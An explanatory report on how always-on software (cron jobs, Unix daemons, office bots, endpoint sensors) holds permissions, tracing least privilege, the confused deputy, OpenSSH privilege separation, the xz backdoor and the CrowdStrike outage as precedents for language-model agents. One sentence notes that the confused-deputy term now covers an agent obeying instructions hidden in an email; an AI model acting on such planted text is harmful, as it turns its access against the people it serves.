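# Precedents from always-on software automation: daemons, trading algorithms and office bots

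## What counts as always-on software, and how it holds permissions

Always-on software is any program that stands ready to act on events or on a schedule, without a new human request each time. Examples include web servers, nightly backups, programs that trade shares, and scripts that log in to office systems and work through a queue of forms. Some of these are decades old, and the people who ran them had to decide what a program may do unsupervised and how anyone would find out if it went wrong. Companies now give similar standing jobs to language models, so those decisions, and the accidents that forced some of them, are worth studying again.

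Always-on software differs from a program that a person starts and watches. Somebody who runs a spreadsheet macro sees the result and can stop if the numbers look odd. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, used a payroll program as their stock example of ordinary software, which "runs once and then goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. They also briefly mentioned a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of the month. That program is always-on under the definition above, even though its payroll arithmetic is the same, because something other than a person now triggers each run.

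Most always-on software does nothing most of the time. Cron, the Unix program that starts scheduled jobs, "runs forever, sleeping most of the time", according to *cron(8)*, its manual page in the Unix Heritage Society (TUHS) archive. A sleeping program uses next to no computing time until something wakes it. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developers' guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly describes an agent as asleep for most of its life and waking for short stretches of work. *Long-running agents*, documentation from Cloudflare, which hosts such programs, describes an agent as an entity that "exists continuously but runs intermittently".

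### What sets it off

The simplest trigger is a schedule, such as one that runs a backup every night. The scheduler cron keeps a table in which each line has five fields, for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and weekday, followed by a command. Once a minute it compares the table with the clock and runs whatever is due. A line with 0 for the minute, 2 for the hour and asterisks in the other fields runs its command at two every morning until somebody deletes the line.

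Other programs wait for an incoming event. For example, an owner sets up an out-of-office reply once, before a holiday, and it then answers each message that arrives. Outside events determine when such a program runs and usually supply data too, so part of its input comes from people its owner has never met. Anthropic warns developers that two simultaneous events can start competing runs of one agent.

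A thermostat repeatedly reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the heating on or off. Franklin and Graesser include it at the very bottom of their class of autonomous agents because its action changes what it will sense next. They exclude a payroll program partly because its output normally has no such effect. Their test is stricter than the one for always-on software, which includes a nightly backup even though it has no feedback. But feedback affects how software can go wrong. For example, a trading program that sells can push down the price it reads a moment later.

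Schedules, events and loops overlap a little (cron runs a loop to provide its schedules), and many systems combine them all, but they need different supervision. With a schedule, the operator knows when to look. With events, a burst of work may arrive at any time. A loop has no finished result to inspect, so any check has to happen between actions.

### Accounts, credentials and permissions

Before a program can read a file or send a payment, the system that holds the file or the money has to establish who is asking and whether they may do it. An account is a named identity on the system. A credential is anything that proves a claim to that identity, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a token. A permission is a specific form of allowed access, so permission to read a file is separate from permission to change it. These meanings have been stable for half a century, and the definition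 of permission comes almost word for word from the glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's survey of computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

An account is different from the credentials used to access it, though people often confuse the two. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of an API key, a secret string that one program presents to another. The key is only a credential, which some identity uses. Changing a leaked key therefore locks out the thief but leaves the account's permissions unchanged.

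A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. US federal policy explicitly provides for such identities in the White House's 2019 memorandum on identity management, which includes a "non-person entity" and an automated technology alongside people and devices. But the *Digital Worker Identity Playbook*, guidance from the US General Services Administration (GSA) on software that does clerical work, notes that agencies usually reuse the process they built for human staff. One result, described in GSA's *Are you securing your digital workforce* (2021), is that programs end up on system or group accounts with excessive privileges. Group accounts also weaken what Saltzer and Schroeder called the "unit of accountability", the holder of an authorization, because if five programs share one account, its log no longer shows which of them took an action.

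### A nightly backup, and why nobody notices its extra powers

Suppose a firm has a file server and a storage machine in another building. At two every morning, cron starts a script that copies all the firm's files to the storage machine.

The storage machine requires proof of identity, and nobody is there at two in the morning to type a password. The credential therefore has to be stored where the script can reach it, either in a file on the disk or in a secrets store. The script also needs permission to read every file, including the payroll and personnel records, or the backup will be incomplete. These are standing permissions, so the account can read everything at any time of day, even though the job may take only forty minutes. Anyone who gets hold of the credential can do the same.

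Agents have the same needs. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) reports that Anthropic's hosted agents gained scheduled runs and stored API keys in a single beta release in June 2026. The agents never see those keys in plain text, which is safer than keeping a password in a file because an agent cannot leak a key it cannot read. But the agent can still do whatever the key allows.

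Suppose the backup fails on its first night because its account can't open one folder. The administrator finds the error in the morning and, busy with other work, gives the account full administrator rights. The backup succeeds the next night and for years afterward. The account can now delete files and create new users, but the script never does either, so the log looks the same as it would if the account had only the access it needed.

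Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mistake that wrongly refuses access is noticed quickly because it stops someone's work, while one that wrongly allows access may go unnoticed because normal use does not include attempts to do improper things. In *Multiview* (2023), Shen, Shan and Zhou describe the same pattern among present-day administrators, who hear from users who are denied access but hardly ever from users who have too much, so the excess tends to be discovered only after an attacker has used it.

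Hurried fixes to access problems can leave a system insecure. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined real cases and traced many of the resulting security mistakes to trial and error, which it attributes partly to error messages that give administrators too little information. Shen and colleagues, citing that paper, report that 38.1% of the cases introduced a security misconfiguration. They then gave five real access problems to 20 people, 11 professionals and nine graduate students. Participants produced insecure fixes 44.0% of the time without the diagnostic tool being tested, and 2.0% of the time with it. The group was small, and laboratory subjects have less to lose than someone responsible for a live server. But administrators also get insecure advice outside the laboratory. In one common case, the account that runs the Apache web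 server lacks access to a single directory, and the usual advice on forums is to open up everything from the home directory down. In another, the answer with the most votes was to switch off Apache's access control altogether.

Ordinary office equipment has the same problem. In a 2023 advisory, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity, noted that printers and scanners may have privileged network accounts so that staff can scan documents straight to a shared drive. These machines also often keep their factory passwords. An intruder who looks up the password can use the scanner's account to move through the rest of the network.

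The available figures on excess permissions come from companies that sell security products. Microsoft (2023) found that software identities in cloud systems outnumbered human ones ten to one and used less than 5% of the permissions they held, and that 80% of them were inactive, double the share in 2021. Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* explains that teams grant access broadly at the start, when nobody yet knows what the program will need, and rarely trim it later. Some permissions that go unused for long periods are still needed, since an account may hold the right to restore a database and use it once in three years. Even a generous allowance for such cases would leave a large surplus.

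### Least privilege

The standard remedy is the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They also gave reasons for the principle, which are easy to overlook when it is repeated as a slogan.

Their main reason was to limit damage from accidents and errors. For example, a backup account that can read files and add new copies, but cannot delete anything, will not wipe the file server even if someone makes a bad mistake when editing the script. They also argued that programs with strong permissions affect one another in unplanned ways, so having fewer such programs reduces the chances of unintended or improper use. Their last reason was that if someone misuses a privilege, auditors need to examine only the programs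 that held it.

Fail-safe defaults, a companion principle in the same paper, means starting with no access and adding permissions for stated reasons. The backup administrator did the reverse, granting everything and leaving any trimming for later. Engineers can also apply least privilege inside a single program by confining the strong permissions to one small part of it, which is called privilege separation. Least privilege also reduces what an outsider gains by tricking a program into misusing its own access, a problem called the confused deputy.

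Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules. The backup job shows one reason for caution, because even under least privilege it must be able to read every file in the firm. Least privilege limits a job's permissions to what it needs, so it helps most with narrow jobs that somebody can describe in advance and much less with broad ones.

### The main kinds

A daemon is a background program on a Unix-like system that waits for a request or a scheduled time and then acts. Cron is a daemon, and so are the programs that deliver mail and serve web pages. Many early daemons ran as root, the account with permission to do anything on the machine.

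Trading algorithms decide or carry out orders on a financial market. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's handbook entry *algorithmic trading* covers systems that set details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. It excludes software that only passes orders to an exchange.

A robotic process automation (RPA) bot is a script that logs in to office programs and performs a fixed sequence of steps, as a clerk would. It might copy figures from emails into an accounting form several hundred times a night. Because it uses screens and logins made for people, it tends to have the same kind of account as a person.

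A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, and chooses and takes actions towards a goal. The operator describes the goal in ordinary language and the model works out the steps, so nobody has a complete list of them beforehand. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote that always-on agents had made a comeback in the previous few months, and attributed this mainly to models' better judgment and falling costs.

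### Five questions, and a skewed sample

Unix servers, stock exchanges, a bank's trading desk, government offices and Wikipedia have little in common as workplaces, so comparing their automation requires asking the same questions about each. How did the software spread? Who installed it and why, and how many copies were there? What did its account allow it to do, including anything its task didn't require? Who watched it, and could that person have stepped in before the harm was done? How did it fail, and what did people change afterwards?

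The well-documented cases behind these answers are mostly failures, because regulators and engineers write long accounts of systems that lost money or went down, but rarely of systems that ran correctly for years. The recorded failures are probably not typical either, since firms have little reason to publish small losses they suffered in private, and excess permissions that no one has exploited mostly go unnoticed.

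This limits what the cases can prove. They are good evidence of how a particular fault got past the people and checks that should have caught it. They cannot give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the systems that ran without trouble. They are also weaker evidence about causes than they seem. If an inquiry finds that a failed system had no limit on the size of its orders, that does not by itself show that the missing limit caused the failure, because many systems that never failed may have lacked one too. The evidence for a control is stronger where there is a record of it stopping something, or where similar systems ran with and without it.

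## Unix daemons: from full control of the machine to split privileges

The first programs called daemons ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s on CTSS, a system that let many people share one IBM mainframe. *The Origin of the word Daemon* (2002) reproduces a later exchange in which Fernando Corbató explained the name to a newspaper columnist. The group he led, part of the Project MAC research effort, took it from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being in physics that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. They applied it to background processes that "worked tirelessly to perform system chores". Corbató had not heard the popular story that the word abbreviates "disk and executive monitor".

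Backup was one of these chores. *Interim total dump and reload program for temporary use*, a staff note by Jerome Saltzer, specified a deliberately crude backup program to use until the regular one, named DAEMON, had proved trustworthy. MIT's *CTSS locally distributed memoranda* dates the note to about June 1965, ten years before Saltzer co-wrote the paper on least privilege. Because the temporary program had to copy every user's files, it counted as a privileged background job, and such jobs could run only while key 23 was held down on the operator's console in the machine room.

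Unix, which Bell Labs began to develop in 1969, inherited the word but had no such key. Its daemons usually start when the machine boots and keep their permissions until it shuts down. By the late 1980s, a networked Unix machine typically ran many of them. Besides cron, these included sendmail, which passed email between machines, and inetd, which listened for network connections for other services and started the right one when a connection came in. Most of these programs came with the operating system, so administrators often never decided separately whether to run each one.

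### Why so many of them ran as root

*Privman* (Kilpatrick, 2003) explains that standard Unix grants every special privilege to the root account and none to any other, so a program that can perform one privileged operation can perform them all. Control over file access is somewhat finer, because Unix also checks which user and group a file belongs to. For most other operations, the author of a daemon could choose only between root and an ordinary account.

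Some daemons needed root only to claim a network port when they started. A network service waits for connections at a numbered port, and Unix traditionally reserves the ports below 1024 for root, including port 25 for mail and port 22 for the remote login service SSH. This stops an ordinary user of a shared machine from setting up a fake login service on one of those ports and collecting passwords. Unless the programmer wrote extra code to give up root after claiming the port, the daemon kept root access for as long as it ran, which could be months.

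Other daemons needed root repeatedly because they worked for every user on the machine. Sendmail had to deliver messages to every user's mailbox. Cron had to run each user's jobs under that user's account, and a Unix process generally needs root to take on another user's identity. A login service has to read the protected password file and then start a session as the user who logged in.

None of these jobs requires the power to erase the disk. The backup administrator in the earlier example gave away too much access because that was the quickest fix, whereas a programmer writing a Unix mail program often had no narrower access to request, but the result was much the same. A programming error in any root daemon put the whole machine at risk, and network daemons took input from anyone who could reach them. Such errors were common. Kilpatrick cited a list of critical vulnerabilities from SANS,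 a security training organization, in which simple programming mistakes accounted for about 40% of the top entries, and complained that programmers were still making the same mistakes as ten years before.

### The confused deputy

A program with strong permissions can also do damage when its code works as its author intended. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" of this happening about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

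The program in the story was a compiler, which translates code people write into a form the machine can run. It was in a system directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file where the compiler would write optional debugging output.

Tymshare's staff then wanted to know which features of the programming language customers used. They changed the compiler to record usage statistics in a file in SYSX, its home directory, and gave it a license to write to files there. The same directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

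Eventually a customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler requested that the operating system open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's license, which covered everything in SYSX, and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could not refuse to write in other people's directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse everything in SYSX either, because some users had legitimate access to files in it. Banning the name BILL would have protected only one of several sensitive files, and the ban would have needed extending for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written. It became wrong later, when the staff granted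 the license for an unrelated purpose. The staff could have foreseen this only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own license, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two. This worked for the compiler, but some other applications needed more than two authorities. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had become so complicated that they contained 14 "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down.

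Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of just its name, and a customer with no right to change the billing records would have no token for them to give. By then Hardy worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on this principle, so he was not a neutral judge of the alternatives. But his account of the failure does not depend on the product. Security researchers still use his term, and now also apply it to a language-model agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email.

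A root daemon acted on users' behalf with full control of the machine. If a print daemon runs as root and prints any file a user names, any user can print the payroll unless the programmer made the daemon check what that user may read. Unix makes this check automatically when the user tries to open the file directly. Programmers who wrote root daemons had to add such checks themselves, and users would probably not complain if one was missing.

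### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, a few weeks after Hardy's article appeared, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one Unix machine to another. It spread through sendmail and through the finger daemon, which told people on other machines who was logged in. It also spread through services that let a user of one machine run commands on another, helped by easily guessed passwords. All of these services ran continuously and accepted requests from other machines by design.

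The worm deleted no files, but it copied itself to the same machines so many times, apparently far more than Morris had intended, that they could do little besides run the copies.

Nobody knows how many machines the worm reached. The usual figure is 6,000, about a tenth of the roughly 60,000 computers then thought to be on the internet. The US General Accounting Office reported the following year that this figure seemed to come from applying MIT's infection rate to the whole network, though other sites had a different mix of machines. A Harvard researcher who had asked around among users put the total at between 1,000 and 3,000. Both the number of infected machines and the size of the network were guesses, so the popular figure could easily be too high by a factor of two or more.

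The worm did not rely on the practice of running everything as root. It made no special effort to become root and did not use root access where it happened to get it. An ordinary account was enough to run a program and open connections to other machines. Tighter permissions would probably not have slowed the worm much, though they would have protected users' files from a more destructive one.

Institutions changed faster than the software did. Within weeks of the outbreak, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had funded much of the early internet, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Administrators had struggled to reach one another during the outbreak, partly because many had disconnected from the network that carried their email. CERT gave them one place to report attacks and learn about fixes. In 1990 several such teams formed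 FIRST, an international forum. This coordination made it easier to fix each hole once somebody had found it, but many daemons still ran as root, so an attacker who exploited the next hole could do as much damage as before.

### Splitting the SSH daemon

Administrators use SSH to log in to remote machines over an encrypted connection. OpenSSH is a free and very widely used version of it. Its daemon, sshd, has both risks described so far, because anyone on the internet can send it data and it needs root to log people in. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) explained how they divided the program so that the part that exchanges data with strangers no longer had root privileges.

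The simplest remedy, giving up root once the daemon has claimed its port, does not work for SSH. The daemon needs root later to start a session under the user's account and to create a terminal for it. It also has to prove the server's identity again whenever the two sides renew their encryption keys, which can happen at any time during a session. Restricting the whole daemon from outside does not help much either. The operating system has no way to detect whether the remote user has logged in, so the restrictions must allow everything that a logged-in user might legitimately do.

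Provos and colleagues instead gave each connection two processes, a monitor and its child. The monitor runs as root and never reads directly from the network. The child handles all the incoming data, but first switches to an otherwise unused account and confines itself to an empty directory where it cannot create files. An attacker who uses a bug in the network code to take over the child gets a process with no access to the file system. The child has to send the monitor a request for anything that requires privilege, and the monitor checks the request against a table of what is allowed at that point in the login.

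| Stage | Requests the monitor accepts from the child |
|---|---|
| Connection opened | Supply parameters for the key exchange; sign the key exchange (once each) |
| Encrypted channel in place | Check whether a user name is valid (once) |
| User name checked | Check a password, or a public key and its signature |
| User logged in | Renew the encryption keys; open or close a terminal |

If the child sends a request that the table does not allow at that stage, the monitor shuts down.

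The design of the permitted requests matters as much as their number. For example, the child cannot request the server's private key. It sends the data to be signed and gets back the signature. Likewise, it sends the password the visitor typed and gets back a yes or a no, without seeing the password database. The monitor also keeps its own record of whether the login succeeded, so a hijacked child cannot get past the login just by reporting success.

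After a successful login, the child needs the user's permissions, but an unprivileged Unix process has no portable way to switch to another user. The child therefore sends the connection's state, including its encryption keys and message counters, to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new child under the user's account, and the new child uses that state to continue the connection. When the new child needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and passes it a file descriptor, the handle a Unix process uses for an open file. As Kilpatrick pointed out, Unix checks permission only when a process opens a file, so a descriptor works as an access token. A descriptor is about as close as ordinary Unix comes to Hardy's capability.

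### What the split contained

Provos and colleagues counted the lines of code on each side of the split, including outside libraries that the daemon relies on. After the split, 8,391 lines (32.3%) still ran with privileges and 17,589 did not. In OpenSSH's own code, the privileged share was about a quarter, and the monitor took up only 900 lines. They changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000 new ones. An average login took 0.777 seconds with the split and 0.775 without it, a difference users would not have noticed.

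From the line counts, they estimated that two thirds of future programming errors would give an attacker no extra privileges. They called this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it depends on errors being spread fairly evenly through the code. The true benefit may well have been larger, because the child ran the code that reads raw network data, where a stranger can most easily reach bugs. But the privileged third included much of the public-key cryptography, which is intricate and also works on data that a visitor supplies.

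The paper's better evidence is a review of five real bugs. Three of them could have given root to someone who had not logged in. They were in a function that processes network packets, the code for challenge-response logins, and zlib, a compression library that other people maintain. The other two, in the code for forwarding channels and for passing Kerberos tickets (a kind of login credential), let someone with an ordinary account become root. With the split in place, an attacker who used any of the first three would have ended up in the empty directory, and a user who exploited either of the other two would have kept only the permissions they already had.

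This analysis deserves some suspicion because the designers were assessing their own work, and they did so on paper, without staging attacks. But some of these bugs came to light only after they had written the code for privilege separation, so they could not have tailored it to those bugs. The zlib bug also matters because even a careful audit of OpenSSH's own code would have missed it. CERT's June 2002 advisory on the challenge-response bug listed privilege separation as a solution.

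Provos and colleagues also listed what a hijacked child process could still do. It could open network connections and exploit other machines that trusted its host's address. It could use so much processor time that the server became unusable. It could also send malformed requests that might trigger a bug in the monitor, so the researchers wanted the monitor to be small and its checks strict.

### Why a short list was possible

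The method works only if someone can list in advance every operation that needs privilege. This was feasible for SSH because there were few such operations. The protocol also fixes their order. No legitimate client needs a password check before the key exchange is complete, so the monitor can treat an earlier request as a sign of attack and close the connection, without needing any information about the client's identity or intentions.

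The protection is much weaker after login, when the list no longer applies. The new child process has all of the user's permissions, because a person who logs in to a server may want to run almost any command there. The monitor still restricts access to root, but it doesn't check whether the user's own commands are sensible. Someone who logs in with a stolen password can read and delete everything the real user could.

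Even a narrow program needs a strict list of permitted operations. Kilpatrick's *Privman* was a library meant to let other programmers split their own daemons, with a configuration file listing what each program could do. For a trivial network service, the file had three entries, which allowed the service to use one port, add to one log file and start copies of itself. Kilpatrick warned that if the privileged part granted every request, the split would provide only "an illusion of security", and that a loose policy might let attackers get what they wanted without breaking any rule. He found it hard to write a policy that was both correct and minimal. Tools that generated policies automatically could offer a first estimate, but they did not check whether a program needed the privileges it was using.

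### Twenty-seven years from principle to default

Saltzer and Schroeder published the principle of least privilege in 1975. Twenty-seven years later, in June 2002, Steves wrote in OpenSSH's *README.privsep* that privilege separation was "now enabled by default" (Steves, 2002). One of the most exposed daemons on the internet now applied the principle to its own internals without administrators having to turn it on.

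Provos and colleagues cited a 1993 paper that showed how to run sendmail with fewer privileges, and several later programs for mail and file transfer had separated their privileges to some degree. But most of those programs had been designed that way from the beginning. Kilpatrick blamed the slow spread of privilege separation mainly on the difficulty of adding it to existing software, and also thought that developers who knew about security problems often set them aside in the rush to add features.

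The OpenSSH work supports his point about the difficulty. Much of the paper is about moving the connection's state from one child process to the next, and the hard part was moving the compression library's memory. In his notes, Steves asked administrators to create a special account and an empty directory, and to turn compression off on systems that lacked certain memory features. The split did not work at all on one configuration of HP-UX, Hewlett-Packard's version of Unix. Logins were no slower, but the software was harder to build and install.

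Making privilege separation the default mattered because many administrators will not tighten a working system on their own, as the forum advice on Apache in the previous section suggests. In July 2024, OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024) went further and removed support for turning privilege separation off, which by then already required changing the source code.

### Two failures in 2024

Two discoveries that year exposed the limits of the split. The first, in March, was a backdoor in xz, a compression library that one volunteer had largely maintained alone. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years, gained the volunteer's trust and become a co-maintainer, and then hid malicious code in two releases. OpenSSH does not use xz, but several Linux distributions had modified sshd to report its status to systemd, the program that starts and manages services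 on most Linux machines. The systemd library they added to do this also loaded xz. Anyone with the right secret key could have run commands as root on an affected server without logging in.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after noticing that SSH logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then the bad versions had reached mostly test and preview editions of Linux. No automatic check or permission limit had caught them, and a slightly better-written backdoor might not have slowed logins enough for him to notice.

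Privilege separation could not have contained this attack, because the hostile code loaded into the part of the daemon that ran as root. An audit of all 900 lines of the original monitor could have found nothing wrong, since the weakness came from a library that the distributions had added for an unrelated convenience. Something similar happened to Hardy's compiler, where a later change made for another purpose undermined sound code. OpenSSH 9.8 introduced its own way to notify systemd without the systemd library, which closes the route this attack used.

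The second discovery was an ordinary mistake. In July 2024 the security company Qualys announced a flaw it named regreSSHion. According to Qualys' *The regreSSHion Bug*, a stranger could use it to gain root access to many Linux servers in their default configuration. Developers had fixed the same flaw in 2006, but a change in October 2020 accidentally removed part of the fix. The flaw was in code that still ran as root, so the unprivileged child process again offered no protection.

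TechTarget's *Critical OpenSSH vulnerability could affect millions of servers* reported that Qualys had counted more than 14 million potentially vulnerable servers exposed to the internet. Attacks were not easy, however. OpenSSH said that a successful attack on older 32-bit systems took an average of six to eight hours of continuous connections under laboratory conditions. An attack on the more common 64-bit systems seemed possible, but nobody had demonstrated one at the time.

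Qualys also described regreSSHion as the first flaw in OpenSSH in nearly two decades to give a stranger full root access. That is a long time for a daemon that so many people attack, especially since the 2003 paper listed three such bugs from the preceding few years. A gap this long is what one would expect if most bugs were in code that no longer ran as root, but it doesn't prove that the split was responsible, because the developers improved much else over the same period.

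### Further splitting, and faster attacks

OpenSSH's developers had begun to divide the daemon again before regreSSHion became public. In May 2024, Damien Miller, one of the project's lead developers, announced in *Splitting sshd* that he had separated the program that listens for connections from the one that handles each session. He wrote that the eventual aim was to put all the privileged code in a completely separate program from the unprivileged code. In the 2003 design the monitor and the child had different permissions but were copies of the same program, so each carried code that it never needed.

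The new listener is much smaller because it no longer has to implement the SSH protocol. In *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?*, Noodén (2024), a user trying to map the new design, traced a single login through four processes: a root listener, a root monitor for the session, a temporary unprivileged process that handles encryption and authentication, and finally a process under the account being logged into. The following April, OpenSSH's *release 10.0* (2025) moved the authentication code into a separate program, so the code a stranger can reach before login shares no memory with the code that handles the rest of the connection.

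Later changes have been smaller. On Linux, the child also runs in a sandbox, an extra restriction that the operating system enforces. Until July 2026, if the sandbox failed to start, the daemon logged the error and continued without it. Since OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026), the daemon stops instead, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse access by default. That release also tightened the checks on data passed between the separated processes.

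This work has become more urgent because AI models now find bugs quickly. In August, OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026) described many AI-assisted bug reports and several cases in which a second researcher independently found a bug that AI tools had already identified. The team concluded that attackers could probably find the same bugs, and began to publish fixes more often instead of holding them for the next planned release.

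In November, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw known as "sshole" within nine hours of its disclosure, as Markovic (2026) reported in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Exploiting 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass in OpenSSH*, attributed the first attempts to botnets and cryptocurrency miners. The flaw affected Alpine Linux and other Linux systems with a particular combination of components. Hansteen (2026), in *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released*, quotes Miller as placing the root cause outside OpenSSH. Miller's team published a workaround the day after learning of the problem.

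The flaw let outsiders into accounts that had no password. Privilege separation offers limited protection against a fault like that, because the monitor relies on the login check. If the check wrongly accepts a visitor, the monitor starts a session with all the account's permissions, as it would for the owner.

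## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024: one update to millions of identical copies

Privilege separation limits the damage a faulty program can do to one machine, but every other machine running the program has the same fault. On 19 July 2024, such a fault in Falcon, CrowdStrike's endpoint security sensor, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

An endpoint is a laptop, desktop or server on an organization's network, and a sensor is an always-on program that monitors it for signs of attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages*, CrowdStrike's Falcon combines a sensor with cloud services that analyze the recorded activity. Falcon reports suspicious events to administrators and handles some threats automatically. Meyers (2024), a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told Congress in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that Falcon's users included 298 of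 the Fortune 500 companies and 43 of the 50 US states.

### Why the sensor runs in the kernel

Part of Falcon is a driver that loads into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and hardware for all other programs. A serious error in a kernel driver crashes the whole machine, whereas a Unix daemon, even one running as root, is a separate process that can crash without stopping the kernel.

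Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives several reasons why security companies accept this risk. A kernel driver can observe activity across the whole system and can load before malware that hides in the startup process. It may also handle heavy network traffic faster, and it is harder to switch off, even for an intruder with administrator rights.

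### Two kinds of update

CrowdStrike updated its Falcon sensor in two ways so that it could recognize new attacks. One was to release new versions of the sensor's code. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that these went first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

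The other kind, Rapid Response Content, was detection rules that the existing code applied. CrowdStrike classed these rules as configuration data and put them through a much lighter process. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI* (2024), Meyers said at the hearing that the company released 10 to 12 content updates every day and had sent the July update to all customers in one session. Even customers who delayed new code received new rules immediately.

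Customers accepted this arrangement because they were paying for speed. Attackers try to move from the first machine they enter to the rest of a network before anyone stops them. Meyers also described a "community immunity", in which an attack on one customer helps CrowdStrike protect all the others, provided they get new rules quickly. But customers had to accept immediate updates, because no setting let them delay the rules by a few hours.

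### The twenty-first field

Most of what is publicly known about the fault comes from CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Microsoft examined crash reports from customers' machines and confirmed the type of memory error, though it did not trace how the update caused it.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, which could detect attacks that misuse named pipes, channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. A definitions file stated that each detection rule of this type would check 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

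The mismatch did no harm for almost five months. CrowdStrike sent out four such rules in March and April, all with a wildcard in the twenty-first field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.

On 19 July the company sent out two more rules, one of which had a specific criterion in the twenty-first field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of named-pipe activity, the sensor tried to read a twenty-first entry from a list of 20. It read a number just past the end of the list and used it as a memory address, but the address was not valid. Because this happened in the kernel, Windows crashed.

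Several checks could have caught the error. The developers' 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in that field. A stress test in March used a rule designed to match any value, so it did not expose the problem either. The Content Validator, a program that checks new rules before release, relied on the definitions file, which wrongly listed 21 inputs. The sensor did not check whether an entry existed before reading it. Microsoft's certification program tested each new version of the sensor with the rules current at the time, so it did not cover rules written later.

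CrowdStrike released the July rules because the March test had succeeded, it trusted the validator, and the earlier rules had worked. Loading the new rules on a single Windows machine first would very probably have revealed the fault.

### Seventy-eight minutes online, days of repair

The update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. It did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or Windows computers that were offline during that time.

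Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it. The sensor starts early in the boot process, so a machine with the bad file could crash on every restart before downloading the replacement. Someone then had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file, often in person.

Sources disagree about how common manual repair was. Congressional Research Service (2024) wrote a few days after the outage that most customers could restart their devices and receive a safe update automatically. But the American Hospital Association credited the recovery partly to hospitals' "manual restoration of millions of computers". That number looks too high, since it would make hospitals a large share of the 8.5 million devices Microsoft estimated were affected. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July, and by 29 July about 99% of its Windows sensors were back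 online.

The outage affected only 1% of machines, but the disruption was widespread because so many of the affected organizations ran essential services. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reported 3,000 canceled flights, 11,800 delayed flights, canceled surgeries and disruption at 911 call centers. Fortune's *CrowdStrike blames ‘undetected error’ for outage that grounded thousands of flights* (2024) also listed banks, retailers and television broadcasters among those affected. The outage also reached CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

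The best measurements of the outage's effects come from hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used scans of hospitals' internet-facing systems and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34.0%). Of the hospital services whose recovery the researchers timed, 58.1% were back within six hours and 7.8% were down for more than 48 hours. The 34% is approximate because external scans miss internal systems and may pick up a few unrelated faults.

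### One fault in a thousand copies

Each organization decided separately to trust Falcon, which was probably reasonable for most of them. But their copies all ran the same faulty code and received the same update, which triggered the fault, so they failed together. The copies did not react to one another, as trading algorithms did in the flash crash of 2010.

Suppose an update has a 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing a system. If 1,000 systems run different software with separate updates, their failures are independent, and the chance that none fails is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If the 1,000 systems are instead identical copies that receive the same update, either all crash or none do.

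| Outcome | 1,000 independent systems | 1,000 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fails | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all fail | effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |

The average is the same in both cases, and so is the risk to any one system. An organization that considers only its own risk therefore has little reason to care how many others use the same product. The difference matters to people who depend on many organizations, such as a patient who needs the next hospital to be working when the nearest one is down.

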